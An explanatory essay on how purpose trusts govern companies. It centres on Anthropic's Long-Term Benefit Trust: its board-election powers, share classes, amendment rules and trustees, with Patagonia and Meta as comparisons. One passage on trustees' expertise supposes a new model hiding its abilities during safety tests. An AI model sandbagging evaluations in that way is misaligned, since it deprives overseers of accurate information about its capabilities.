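# Long-term benefit and purpose trusts as governance devices at AI companies

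## What is a purpose trust, and how can one control a company?

A purpose trust is a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property to serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The property can include shares in a company. If those shares carry votes, the trustees can help choose the company's board of directors and so influence how the company behaves, even if they own very little of it. A purpose trust has been an owner of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia since 2022. Among AI developers, the main example is the Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the Trust"), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set up in 2023 to help hold it to its mission. Anthropic has been publicly traded since November 2026, and the Trust elects the majority of its board. OpenAI gives a comparable power to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

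Some critics think the Trust is too weak to protect Anthropic's mission, while others complain that it is accountable to no one. Both complaints depend on details of company and trust law, mostly the law of Delaware, which governs Anthropic and most other large American companies.

### Who controls an ordinary company

Stockholders own a company but do not run it. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do. In practice the board also hires the chief executive and can fire them. Stockholders elect the directors at an annual meeting, where by default the candidates with the most votes win. The holders of a majority of the shares can also remove a director without giving a reason, unless the directors serve staggered terms.

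A stockholder who wants the company to withdraw a dangerous product cannot order it to. The stockholder has to vote in directors who will withdraw it, or make the current directors fear losing their seats.

Under the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote unless the company's certificate of incorporation (the charter it files with the state) sets a different rule. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before its listing, Class A shares carry one vote each. Class N shares, which mostly belong to business partners, carry almost none, although both classes have the same claim on the company's money. The co-founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters but no economic rights. The judge in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Colon v. Bumble Inc* (2023) observed that insiders who issue non-voting stock can keep control however little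 of the company they own.

Founders usually use this freedom for themselves, but two further rules let a trust use it too. First, a charter can give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Second, trustees may vote the shares they hold in trust. A company can therefore issue a special class of stock to trustees and let them alone fill certain board seats, however many ordinary shares anyone else buys. Only a change to the charter would take that right away. Anthropic's version is its Class T stock, which belongs to the Trust.

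### What a public benefit corporation changes

Directors of an ordinary company run into trouble when putting the public first costs money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gives an example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). When Elon Musk bid for Twitter in 2022, he offered far more than the directors' advisers said the company was worth. Gadinis thinks refusing would therefore have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police the public square.

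Delaware offers a legal form that loosens this constraint. A public benefit corporation is still a for-profit company, but the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires its directors to balance three things:

- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- a specific public benefit that the company names in its charter, which for Anthropic is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

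If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its board could have considered more than the price when deciding whether to sell the company. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Few publicly traded companies are, and Ortutay's examples (the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software firm Veeva) are all far smaller than those two.

Very few people can enforce the duty to balance. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company trades on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. An ordinary company has no such minimum for a derivative suit (one that a stockholder brings on the company's behalf), according to Open Casebook. The $2 million figure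 is the lower one for any listed company worth more than $100 million. Going public therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue on this ground, since 2% of a company worth $1 trillion, for example, would be $20 billion. A pension fund can easily meet a $2 million minimum, but most individuals cannot, and a person whom the company has harmed but who owns no stock cannot sue under this rule.

Plaintiffs who get into court then face a standard that favors directors. A director meets the duty to balance if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A director who never looked at the risks of a new AI model, or who stood to gain personally from releasing it, would fail this test, but one who read the risk assessment carefully and then chose the revenue would probably pass. Delaware also lets charters spare directors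 from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones. Unless the charter says otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty when the director has no conflict of interest.

The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on its progress on the public benefit. But the board picks the objectives and the standards of measurement, and the law does not require the company to publish the report or have an outsider check it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The statute lets directors pursue the public benefit even then, but does little to make them do so.

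### Anthropic's case for a new kind of stockholder

Anthropic had reached a similar view of its own legal form by 2023. When it published the details of the Trust, it began by noting that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors. Companies also often pay directors in stock. Every strong pressure on a board therefore pushes it towards financial returns, even if the law permits it to consider other interests.

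Company directors usually answer only to people with a financial stake. For many companies this does limited harm, because customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over prices and terms. The general public has no contract with the company, so it cannot charge for the damage it suffers or pay for the good it receives. Economists call these side effects externalities. Anthropic argues that AI may create larger ones than any earlier technology, from national security threats to economic upheaval, before laws and social norms catch up. The public benefit form lets directors weigh these effects but doesn't change whom they answer to. Anthropic wanted directors to answer partly to people without a financial stake, so it left the board in charge but changed who elects most of it, creating what it called "a different kind of stockholder".

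The Delaware statute supports the diagnosis, since it gives no one outside the company any means of enforcement. The Class T stock is only a partial remedy, because it changes the election and removal of directors but not the other pressures Anthropic lists, lawsuits and pay. It also gives a vote to a handful of trustees rather than to the public, and those trustees have to judge the public's interest well and be willing to remove directors over it.

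Anthropic did not expect them to do this often. It thought public benefit and commercial success would align in most day-to-day decisions, and that the Trust would focus on extreme events. One of its examples was ensuring that the company's leaders have reason to check new models for catastrophic risks, rather than prioritizing being first to market above everything else.

### Trusts with a purpose and no beneficiary

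Anthropic could have given the special stock to a person, a committee or a charity. It chose a trust, and a rather unusual sort.

In an ordinary trust, an owner (the settlor) transfers property to trustees, who must manage it for beneficiaries. A grandmother might leave shares to a trustee for her grandchildren. If the trustee squanders the shares, the grandchildren can sue, and that threat discourages misconduct. The trustees of a purpose trust must pursue an aim rather than serve beneficiaries, so there are no beneficiaries to sue them if they neglect it.

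English judges long considered a trust invalid if no one could enforce it. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* describes *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts*, in which the settlor had directed trustees to spend a fund on good relations between nations and the independence of newspapers. The court held the trust void, in part because no one could enforce it.

Charitable trusts, which can also serve a cause instead of named people, avoid this problem because the attorney general can step in on the public's behalf. But the cause must count as charitable. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts* (2023) limits that category to religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes. Governing a profit-making company to balance its investors' interests against those of the rest of humanity does not fit easily on that list.

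Delaware solved the problem by statute. The Delaware Code validates a trust for any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment", even if the trust is not charitable and has no beneficiary. An "enforcer" takes the beneficiary's place and has the right to take the trustees to court. The trust's terms can name an enforcer. If they do not, or if the last enforcer can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery appoints one. By default, an enforcer is a fiduciary, who must use this power loyally for the trust's purpose and not for private ends.

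Whoever drafts a purpose trust has great influence over who can enforce it, because the terms can give one person the exclusive right to do so. Outsiders can ask the court to appoint or replace an enforcer only if their interest in the purpose goes beyond that of the general public, and the terms can remove even this option. Requiring more than a general interest is awkward for a trust meant to benefit humanity, because most people have only a general interest in its purpose.

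Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed Anthropic's Trust as the company's outside counsel, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust Agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. They mention no enforcer who represents the public. Most of those who can sue the trustees for neglecting the mission are therefore people whose financial interests the trustees are supposed to weigh against it.

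### Patagonia: all of the votes, 2% of the stock

Patagonia separates votes from money almost completely. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, wanted the company's wealth to go to environmental causes without a change in its values. A sale might have brought in an owner with other priorities, and Chouinard (2022) wrote in *Earth is now our only shareholder* that a stock market listing would have been a "disaster". In September 2022 the family instead gave its shares to two new owners.

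| New owner | Share of all stock | Votes | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patagonia Purpose Trust | 2% | All | Protects the company's purpose and values |
| Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit | 98% | None | Spends the dividends on environmental causes |

Fortune (2022) valued the Collective's 98% at around $3 billion, which would make the Patagonia Purpose Trust's stake worth about $60 million. In the press release announcing the change, *Kicking off its next 50 years* (2022), Patagonia projected an annual dividend of roughly $100 million. The Collective receives most of that money but has no say in how Patagonia earns it.

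Patagonia's board and chief executive run the business, but the Patagonia Purpose Trust must approve who sits on the board and any change to the company's charter. It can therefore veto a new statement of purpose, or an end to the practice of giving 1% of sales to environmental groups. According to Fast Company, it could also remove the chief executive in a case of abuse if the board failed to act.

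Oversight of the Patagonia Purpose Trust rests mostly with the Chouinard family. According to the company, the family elects and supervises the trust's leadership, and family members also sit on Patagonia's board and guide the Collective's giving. A sceptical article in Fortune (2022), published a week after the announcement, concluded that the family had given away the profits but kept strong control. That description seems right, but it is less damning than it sounds, because the family can no longer sell the company or live off its dividends. Patagonia argues that nobody has a financial reason to let the purpose drift, because the stock can never be sold and no individual benefits from it. The trust has no beneficiary to enforce its purpose, so an independent "Protector" has the power to do so.

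A perpetual purpose trust owns a majority of Organically Grown Company, a produce distributor in Oregon, and has voting control. A chart of the structure in the Oregon Legislature's *Governance Purpose Trust Ownership of Organically Grown Company* includes a trustee, a trust protector, a stewardship committee and stakeholder representatives.

Patagonia's arrangement was also easier to set up than Anthropic's, because one family held all the voting stock and was willing to give it up, and no outside investors expected a return. Anthropic has raised money from many investors who do expect a return, and they share the company with the Trust.

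### Meta: a trust without votes

A purpose trust does not have to control the company that creates it. In October 2019 Facebook, now Meta, created one under the same Delaware statute to support its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The trustees own and fund a limited liability company that runs the Board. The trust's text is public in the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023).

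The agreement gives the Board some protection. Meta cannot revoke the trust or take back the money at will, and no one can end a Board member's contract without the individual trustees' consent. But Meta kept several means of influence. The trustees need its consent to amend the agreement or the Board's charter, and with two exceptions, the agreement does not oblige Meta to put in more money.

The larger difference from Patagonia is what the trust owns. Apart from their interest in the company that runs the Board, the trustees may keep the trust's funds only in a single US government money market fund, unless Meta agrees otherwise. They have no Meta stock to vote. Meta promises in the agreement that it intends to follow the Board's rulings on individual pieces of content, but the trustees could not replace Meta's directors if they broke that promise.

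## What can Anthropic's Trust do, and who can change or override it?

The Trust's one strong power is to elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors. Its other rights are weaker. Anthropic must warn it before certain major actions, and its trustees advise the company's leaders. The Trust cannot itself stop the release of a model, and Anthropic's founders and employees can apparently overrule it if they act together.

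### Electing and removing directors

When Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, the Trust could elect only one of the company's five directors. Morley and colleagues write that this number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years in any event. Anthropic chose a gradual increase because it wanted time to correct the design if the design worked badly, and because it suspected that young companies often do best with simple governance.

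As a first step, the Trust was to elect a director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps until May 2024. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the Trust who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, asked about the delay in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The last step came earlier than planned. The board now has seven seats, and according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the Trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026. In an April 14 statement quoted by the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority.

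Trustees cannot give Class T directors orders. These directors have the same duty to balance competing interests as every other Anthropic director. The trustees' influence comes from choosing people they think will strike that balance well and from being able to remove those who don't.

Under the certificate of incorporation as it stood in March 2025, certain matters listed in a separate agreement with investors could require approval from either the investors' own director or at least 61% of the board. On a board of five, 61% means four votes, so three Class T directors, though a majority, could not have decided those matters alone. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the certificate no longer contained this rule by October 2026.

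### What one empty seat does

The Trust's majority among sitting directors lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and on October 7 loops reported that the Trust had not yet replaced him. The Trust could still elect four of seven directors, but it had chosen only three of the six then serving.

According to loops's reading of the certificate then in force, if a board of six splits three to three, the chief executive breaks the tie, as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. Suppose the three Class T directors want to delay a new model and the other three, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, want to release it. Amodei gets an extra vote and the release goes ahead. On a motion to dismiss Amodei, he would have a conflict and lose the extra vote, but a tied motion would still fail. With the fourth Class T seat filled, the Class T directors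 could win both votes four to three if all four agreed.

The example shows how easily a majority of one can be lost, although directors do not have to vote in blocs like this and Anthropic adopted a new charter when it listed. The Trust was also responsible for the vacancy, because the seat was its to fill, and loops urged it to hurry.

Zinner reports that, according to the final prospectus, one of the Trust's four board seats carries an additional approval requirement. Whoever gives that approval can block the Trust's choice for that seat, so the Trust can freely fill only three of the seven board seats, which is less than a majority.

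### Notice, information and advice

The Class T stock also entitles the Trust to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company or its business. loops gives two examples from the certificate: transferring a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of the shares. An earlier version of the certificate set the notice period for large share transfers at five calendar days.

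Notice gives the trustees a chance to object, to talk to the directors they elected or, in an extreme case, to replace them before the deal closes, but it does not let the trustees veto it. Five days is not long for trustees to understand a complicated transaction, agree on a response and find new directors.

The trustees can find out what the company is doing without waiting for a formal notice. Morley and colleagues describe a separate agreement that lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense far out of proportion to the benefit. The arrangement seems fairly generous on paper, but its value depends on trustees knowing what to ask for.

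Finally, the trustees advise Anthropic, which describes this as one of the Trust's two roles, alongside choosing directors. Anthropic says the advice covers both the benefits and the risks of advanced AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, writes that the trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those that involve AI's risks and its effects on society. That description includes safety policy, but the leaders can reject the advice.

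### Can the Trust block a model release?

Press accounts have differed on the Trust's powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said the Trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. The article appeared four days before Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration document a company must publish before selling shares to the public.

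The first page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) limits the Class T stock to electing and removing directors and gives it no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 also explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy. The Trust therefore has no direct veto over a model release.

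The Trust does have an indirect way to stop a release. The trustees could tell the Class T directors that the release looked reckless and, if the directors disagreed, remove them and elect others who would vote to stop it. This would be slow and very public, and would probably work only once or twice before the company's relationship with the Trust broke down. The threat of removal could matter more than removal itself, because directors who know they can lose their seats may take the trustees' concerns seriously beforehand.

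The trustees choose most of Anthropic's board but have no say in daily decisions. Many decisions that affect safety are small and quick, such as how long to test a model or which warning signs to investigate. Executives and staff make them, and the board supervises the executives. Some people object that the Trust therefore cannot do much for safety. Anthropic designed the Trust this way. Trustees who approved individual releases would in effect be a second board, with less information than the first.

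The Trust's choices have some influence on the company's safety work. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the S-1, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. According to loops, both hold seats that the Trust fills. The Trust would more likely influence a release through this committee than through a mass dismissal of directors.

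### Who votes on what since the listing

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic completed the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). The company now has five classes of stock with quite different financial and voting rights.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary stockholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
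| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the Trust does not. The single Class F share carries more than half of that vote, so the founders decide all three seats if they agree among themselves. Before the listing, according to loops, ordinary stockholders elected two of these directors and preferred stockholders, mainly investors, elected one. Investors have therefore lost their guaranteed seat. The Trust and the founders' company can now fill the whole board, and public stockholders cannot outvote either of them.

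*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one exception. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so ordinary stockholders would decide the outcome.

The founders' 50.1% is a share of the stockholder vote, while the Trust's four seats are on the board, so it makes no sense to add them together or compare their size. The founders cannot use their majority to elect a Class T director, and the Trust has no say when stockholders vote on matters such as an investor's proposal about executive pay.

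The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Such companies can skip some requirements, including an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee, KSL reports. The Trust's control therefore allows a company insider to sit on the committee, even though Anthropic set up the Trust to make its board more independent.

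The Class F share, which gives the founders their special vote, disappears once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Class A holders would then control the general vote, but the Trust would still elect a majority of the board, because the Class T stock does not expire. The directors would also divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so only about a third would come up for election each year.

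Staggered board terms make a hostile takeover slower, but they could also weaken the Trust. Directors with staggered terms normally can't be removed without cause, so the trustees could dismiss Class T directors at will only if the charter allowed it.

### Two documents and three ways to change them

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation creates the Class T stock and defines its rights. The Trust Agreement governs the Trust, which holds the stock, and sets out how trustees are chosen. Someone who wanted to weaken the Trust could try to amend the certificate to remove the stock's right to elect directors, or amend the Trust Agreement to change who controls the stock.

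In 2023 Anthropic's lawyers, Morley and colleagues, wrote that both documents used the same set of procedures for important changes. There were three ways to make one:

- The trustees and the stockholders both agree.
- The trustees and Anthropic's directors both agree, but only until the Trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders agrees, with or without the trustees.

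Under those terms, trustees and directors lost the option to act together when the Trust gained its fourth seat in February 2026. The time limit makes sense because without it, trustees could elect a friendly board and then rewrite the rules with its help, and stockholders would have no say.

Anthropic intended the required supermajority to grow over time, arguing that it would need to revise the structure less as it gained experience and that the stakes would be higher by then. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists 75% of the voting power, subject to a condition, as one of the thresholds that applied before November 2025. By late 2025 the certificate required either 85% of the voting stock or all of the following: 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the stock from Anthropic's first major funding round (Series A), and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Holders of more than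 15% of the votes could block the first option, and holders of just over a quarter of the founders' shares could block the second.

The 2023 certificate also required at least 75% of the directors to approve a change to it that affected the Trust. Once the Trust had elected a majority of the directors, the others could not have reached 75% alone.

Anthropic amended the certificate again in September 2026, as it prepared to list. The most visible change affecting the Trust was a reverse split on September 17, which turned its 1,000 Class T shares into one. This change was cosmetic because the Trust owns the whole class, so it elects the same directors with one share as it did with 1,000.

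### Could stockholders make the Trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman worried mainly about the supermajority of stockholders that could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic and its lawyers had both disclosed this power, but at first they did not say how large the majority had to be or who held the voting shares. If a few friendly investors had enough votes, they could remove the Trust's powers as soon as it became inconvenient. Stein-Perlman argued in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that nobody could assess this "failsafe" without that information. The copy of the certificate obtained from Delaware included some thresholds, but the Trust Agreement was still secret.

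Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, a power the magazine called a "kill switch".

The lawyers make a good case for a failsafe. Trustees choose their own successors, so if a group of them became incompetent or pursued a private agenda, ordinary elections could never remove them. Morley and colleagues present the stockholders' power to override the trustees as a protection against this. Anthropic also called the whole structure an experiment, and it would be reckless to make an experiment impossible to stop. These are reasons for somebody to have that power, but they don't show that it should be the company's stockholders, since the Trust exists partly to resist their financial interests.

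In the October 2026 version of the certificate, loops found nothing that would let other stockholders override the Trust. Holders of several other classes of stock could vote to convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares, but the Trust would also have to consent. From this, loops inferred that any means of dismantling the Trust must lie in the Trust Agreement. I think the consent requirement offers little reassurance if stockholders can amend that agreement to install new trustees, because the new trustees could then consent to the conversion.

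The listing settled much of the argument about secrecy. loops had called on Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, which it did on October 26, more than three years after it created the Trust. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements among the 33 exhibits to the S-1. loops had also noticed that the certificate referred to a "Voting Agreement", which might have bound the Trust to vote in a particular way. Rijo lists a stockholders' agreement but no document with that name.

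The 2026 documents also give less reason to fear that Amazon and Google could vote the Trust away. Zinner puts their stakes after the offering at 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but all their shares are Class N, which has no general vote. An activist investor who bought every Class A share would hold only 49.9% of the general vote, so nobody can assemble a supermajority of that vote without the founders.

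Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E stock exists only for votes on a few limited matters, and according to Rijo, holders lose it if they go to work for a competitor.

Stein-Perlman was right that others could override the Trust, but the most likely threat now comes from the people inside the company whose decisions the Trust is supposed to check, rather than from outside investors. Their need for employee support is an obstacle, since many employees may care about the mission and could refuse to help. But employees also work for the founders, and those who own ordinary shares have money at stake.

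KSL reports that if the Class T stock lost its powers, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. The Trust's four seats would presumably pass to the general vote. The founders could then elect the entire board as long as the Class F share existed.

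## Who are the trustees, how are they chosen, and to whom do they answer?

Four trustees now choose most of Anthropic's board: a global health executive, a national security expert, a former central banker and an astrophysicist. They cannot own stock in the company, and ordinarily nobody outside the Trust votes on whether they remain trustees.

### How trustees get and lose their seats

Anthropic's board picked the first trustees. The company had written an earlier version of the Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021, but that committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, which left time to look for members. Anthropic announced the first five trustees in 2023, after a year of searching and interviews.

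Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, as many nonprofit boards do. They choose "in consultation with Anthropic", a phrase the company used when Richard Fontaine joined in June 2025 and has repeated since. Fontaine mentioned conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei as well as the Trust's team, so the company's two most senior executives apparently meet at least some candidates before they are chosen. Trustees have to work with these executives, and a meeting may reveal conflicts of interest, but it also gives management a chance to discourage the Trust from choosing someone difficult.

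Trustees serve one-year terms, which are evidently renewable, because Neil Buddy Shah has been a trustee since 2023. The simplest way to remove a trustee is therefore not to re-elect them when their term ends. A court could also remove a trustee for a serious breach of trust if someone with the right to sue asked it to. A large enough majority of stockholders might also be able to replace trustees by amending the Trust Agreement.

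Short terms make it easier to correct a bad appointment, but also easier to remove a trustee who dissents. Governors of the Federal Reserve get 14-year terms so that politicians can't easily replace them after an unpopular decision. A trustee who wants to dismiss a director over a reckless release, and whose colleagues disagree, could be off the Trust within a year.

Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and take no share of its profits. Stan (2026) writes in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* that they are paid only for their time. The ban on stock matters more as the company grows. Even 0.01% of a company worth $1 trillion is $100 million, and a trustee with that much at stake would find it hard to think clearly about a delay that might halve the share price. A large enough fee could have a similar effect, since a trustee would lose it along with the seat.

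### Nine trustees for five seats

| Trustee | Position on joining | Joined | Left | Reason for leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving | |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | 2023 | December 2023 | To avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 | To become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
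| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 (announced) | End of term |
| Zachary Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | 2023 | January 2026 (announced) | End of term |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 | To become an Anthropic executive |
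| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished fellow, Brookings Institution | July 2026 | Still serving | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of physics and astronomy, Harvard | October 2026 | Still serving | |

Shah was already chair when Anthropic introduced the first trustees, and he seems to have been the first person in the role. He is the only current trustee whom Anthropic's board chose. Anthropic (2026) announced Bahl's and Robinson's departures together with Cuéllar's arrival.

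At least one of the Trust's five seats has been empty since Matheny left in December 2023. The Trust had only three trustees from April 2024 until Fontaine joined. It had three again in early 2026, when it chose two directors for a company that investors valued at $965 billion that May, according to Kahn. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two of them could have chosen both directors. Stubbs has since joined as the fourth trustee, and Cuéllar's old seat still appears to be empty.

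### Fewer AI safety specialists

Several of the founding trustees came from AI safety or effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and that helped fund early work on AI risk. Christiano is a well-known AI safety researcher. Robinson led one effective altruist organization when he joined and another, the Centre for Effective Altruism, when he left. Bahl and Shah ran organizations in global health, a cause the movement's donors favor.

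Every trustee who has joined since 2025 comes from security, law, economics or science, and Anthropic has given a reason for each appointment. Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Cuéllar had served on California's Supreme Court and co-led a state working group on advanced AI models. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) quoted Daniela Amodei as hoping that he would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. Stubbs was on one of the teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is speeding up, and he advises the US government on defense and technology. Kahn quotes Amodei praising Stubbs's record of following the data "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field".

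None of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety, the first kind of expertise listed in Anthropic's S-1. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Whether that is a weakness depends on what trustees need to do. To choose directors, they mostly need to judge character and experience, and someone who has run a central bank or a large scientific project has probably had more practice at this than a machine learning researcher. AI may also do harm through wars or mass unemployment, which Fontaine and Bernanke understand better than most safety researchers do. The change may have made the Trust more independent, since several of Anthropic's early investors had ties to effective altruism too. None of the four trustees built a career in Silicon Valley, and Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor, told Ortutay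 that people in that "bubble" really think their work is good for humanity.

The case for more technical expertise is strongest when the trustees must decide whether to replace a director. Suppose Anthropic's staff disagree about whether a new model is hiding its abilities during tests. The trustees would have to judge whether the board had taken the concern seriously enough, and they might not know which questions to ask. They do not all need to be specialists, though, because they can ask the company for resources and could use them to hire advisers.

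Some critics in the AI safety community have suggested going further, with at least one full-time trustee and a safety researcher who reports to the Trust and whom Anthropic cannot fire. All the current trustees have other positions, and Shah and Fontaine each run an organization. The suggestion seems good, and cheap for a company of Anthropic's size.

Trustees' views also can't be reliably inferred from their résumés. Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, which suggests that he takes the risks of AI seriously.

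### The directors they chose

The Trust has elected four directors. In May 2024, Anthropic expected the Trust to gain the second and third seats that July and November. The table matches directors to seats in the order the directors were appointed.

| Seat | Available to the Trust | First director chosen | Announced | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | September 2023 | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | 8 months |
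| Second | July 2024 (expected) | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | 10 months |
| Third | November 2024 (expected) | Chris Liddell, former Trump White House official | February 2026 | 15 months |
| Fourth | February 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | 2 months |

Critics complained that the Trust was slow to use its main power, and said the delay suggested either inattention or deference to management. Defenders replied that the dates were the earliest on which the Trust could act, not deadlines, and that it was reasonable to spend months finding the right person. A good candidate might first have to sell shares in a competitor, for example, or wait out a restriction after a government job. Trustees might also keep a list of people they could appoint quickly in an emergency.

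The defense is convincing for a gap of two months and tolerable for eight, but fifteen months is a long time to delay an appointment that would have given the Trust a majority of a five-person board. The third seat was probably not empty during that time, since Anthropic had five directors in five seats by the middle of 2025. Daniela Amodei may have stayed in a seat that had passed to the Trust. If so, the trustees either were content to keep a co-founder there or did not want a confrontation over replacing her, and the Trust has not explained which it was.

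loops presumed that Kreps resigned in May 2026 because of a conflict of interest. More than four months later the Trust had still not replaced him. That delay is harder to excuse than the earlier ones, since by then the trustees had recruited directors four times.

The choices are conventional. Hastings is now the lead independent director, according to KSL. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic emphasized that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. His background is arguably the most relevant to safety, because drug companies must test a product for harm before they sell it. Shah described the Trust's role as appointing directors who will responsibly balance stockholders' interests with the mission. Experienced executives are reasonable choices by that standard, but they would disappoint anyone who hoped the Trust would put an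 AI safety researcher on the board.

Anthropic has not always made clear which directors the Trust chose. It credited the Trust when announcing Narasimhan's appointment but did not mention the Trust when announcing Liddell's, and loops had to work out by elimination that Liddell holds a Trust seat. People can hardly judge the trustees' choices without knowing which directors they chose.

### A trustee joins the company

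Cuéllar was a trustee for about seven months. When he joined in January 2026, he planned to leave the Carnegie Endowment that July and return to Stanford to run a research center and a scholarship program. Kahn reports that Cuéllar left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

The move shows a gap in the Trust's protections. The bar on owning stock stops trustees from profiting while they serve, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic also has a reason to please its executives, and the job could be worth far more than a trustee's fee. Cuéllar was on the Trust when it chose Liddell and Narasimhan, who now help supervise the management team he has joined. He was also on it when it chose Bernanke, who can vote to replace Liddell and Narasimhan.

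None of this shows that Cuéllar did anything wrong. He may not have thought about working for Anthropic until shortly before he left, and he gave up his seat when he took the job. His knowledge of government made him an obvious candidate. The company may also benefit from an executive who has spent months thinking about its mission from the outside.

But a safeguard has to work even when observers can't see people's motives. For the same reason, governments often make officials wait before working for companies they regulated. Anthropic could promise not to hire trustees for, say, two years after they leave the trust. It would occasionally lose a good recruit, but the trustees' independence would be much easier to believe. Matheny set a stricter standard in 2023, when he resigned as a trustee because RAND's policy work might create a conflict.

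Stubbs's case is milder. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he joined the Trust less than three weeks after Harvard announced he was leaving his post as a generative AI adviser. In that post he had helped Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences get access to several companies' models, including Claude. He was acting for a customer, so he had an interest in getting a good deal from Anthropic and no obvious reason to favor it. But he remains on the faculty's AI committee and should probably stay out of its decisions about Anthropic's products.

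### To whom do the trustees answer?

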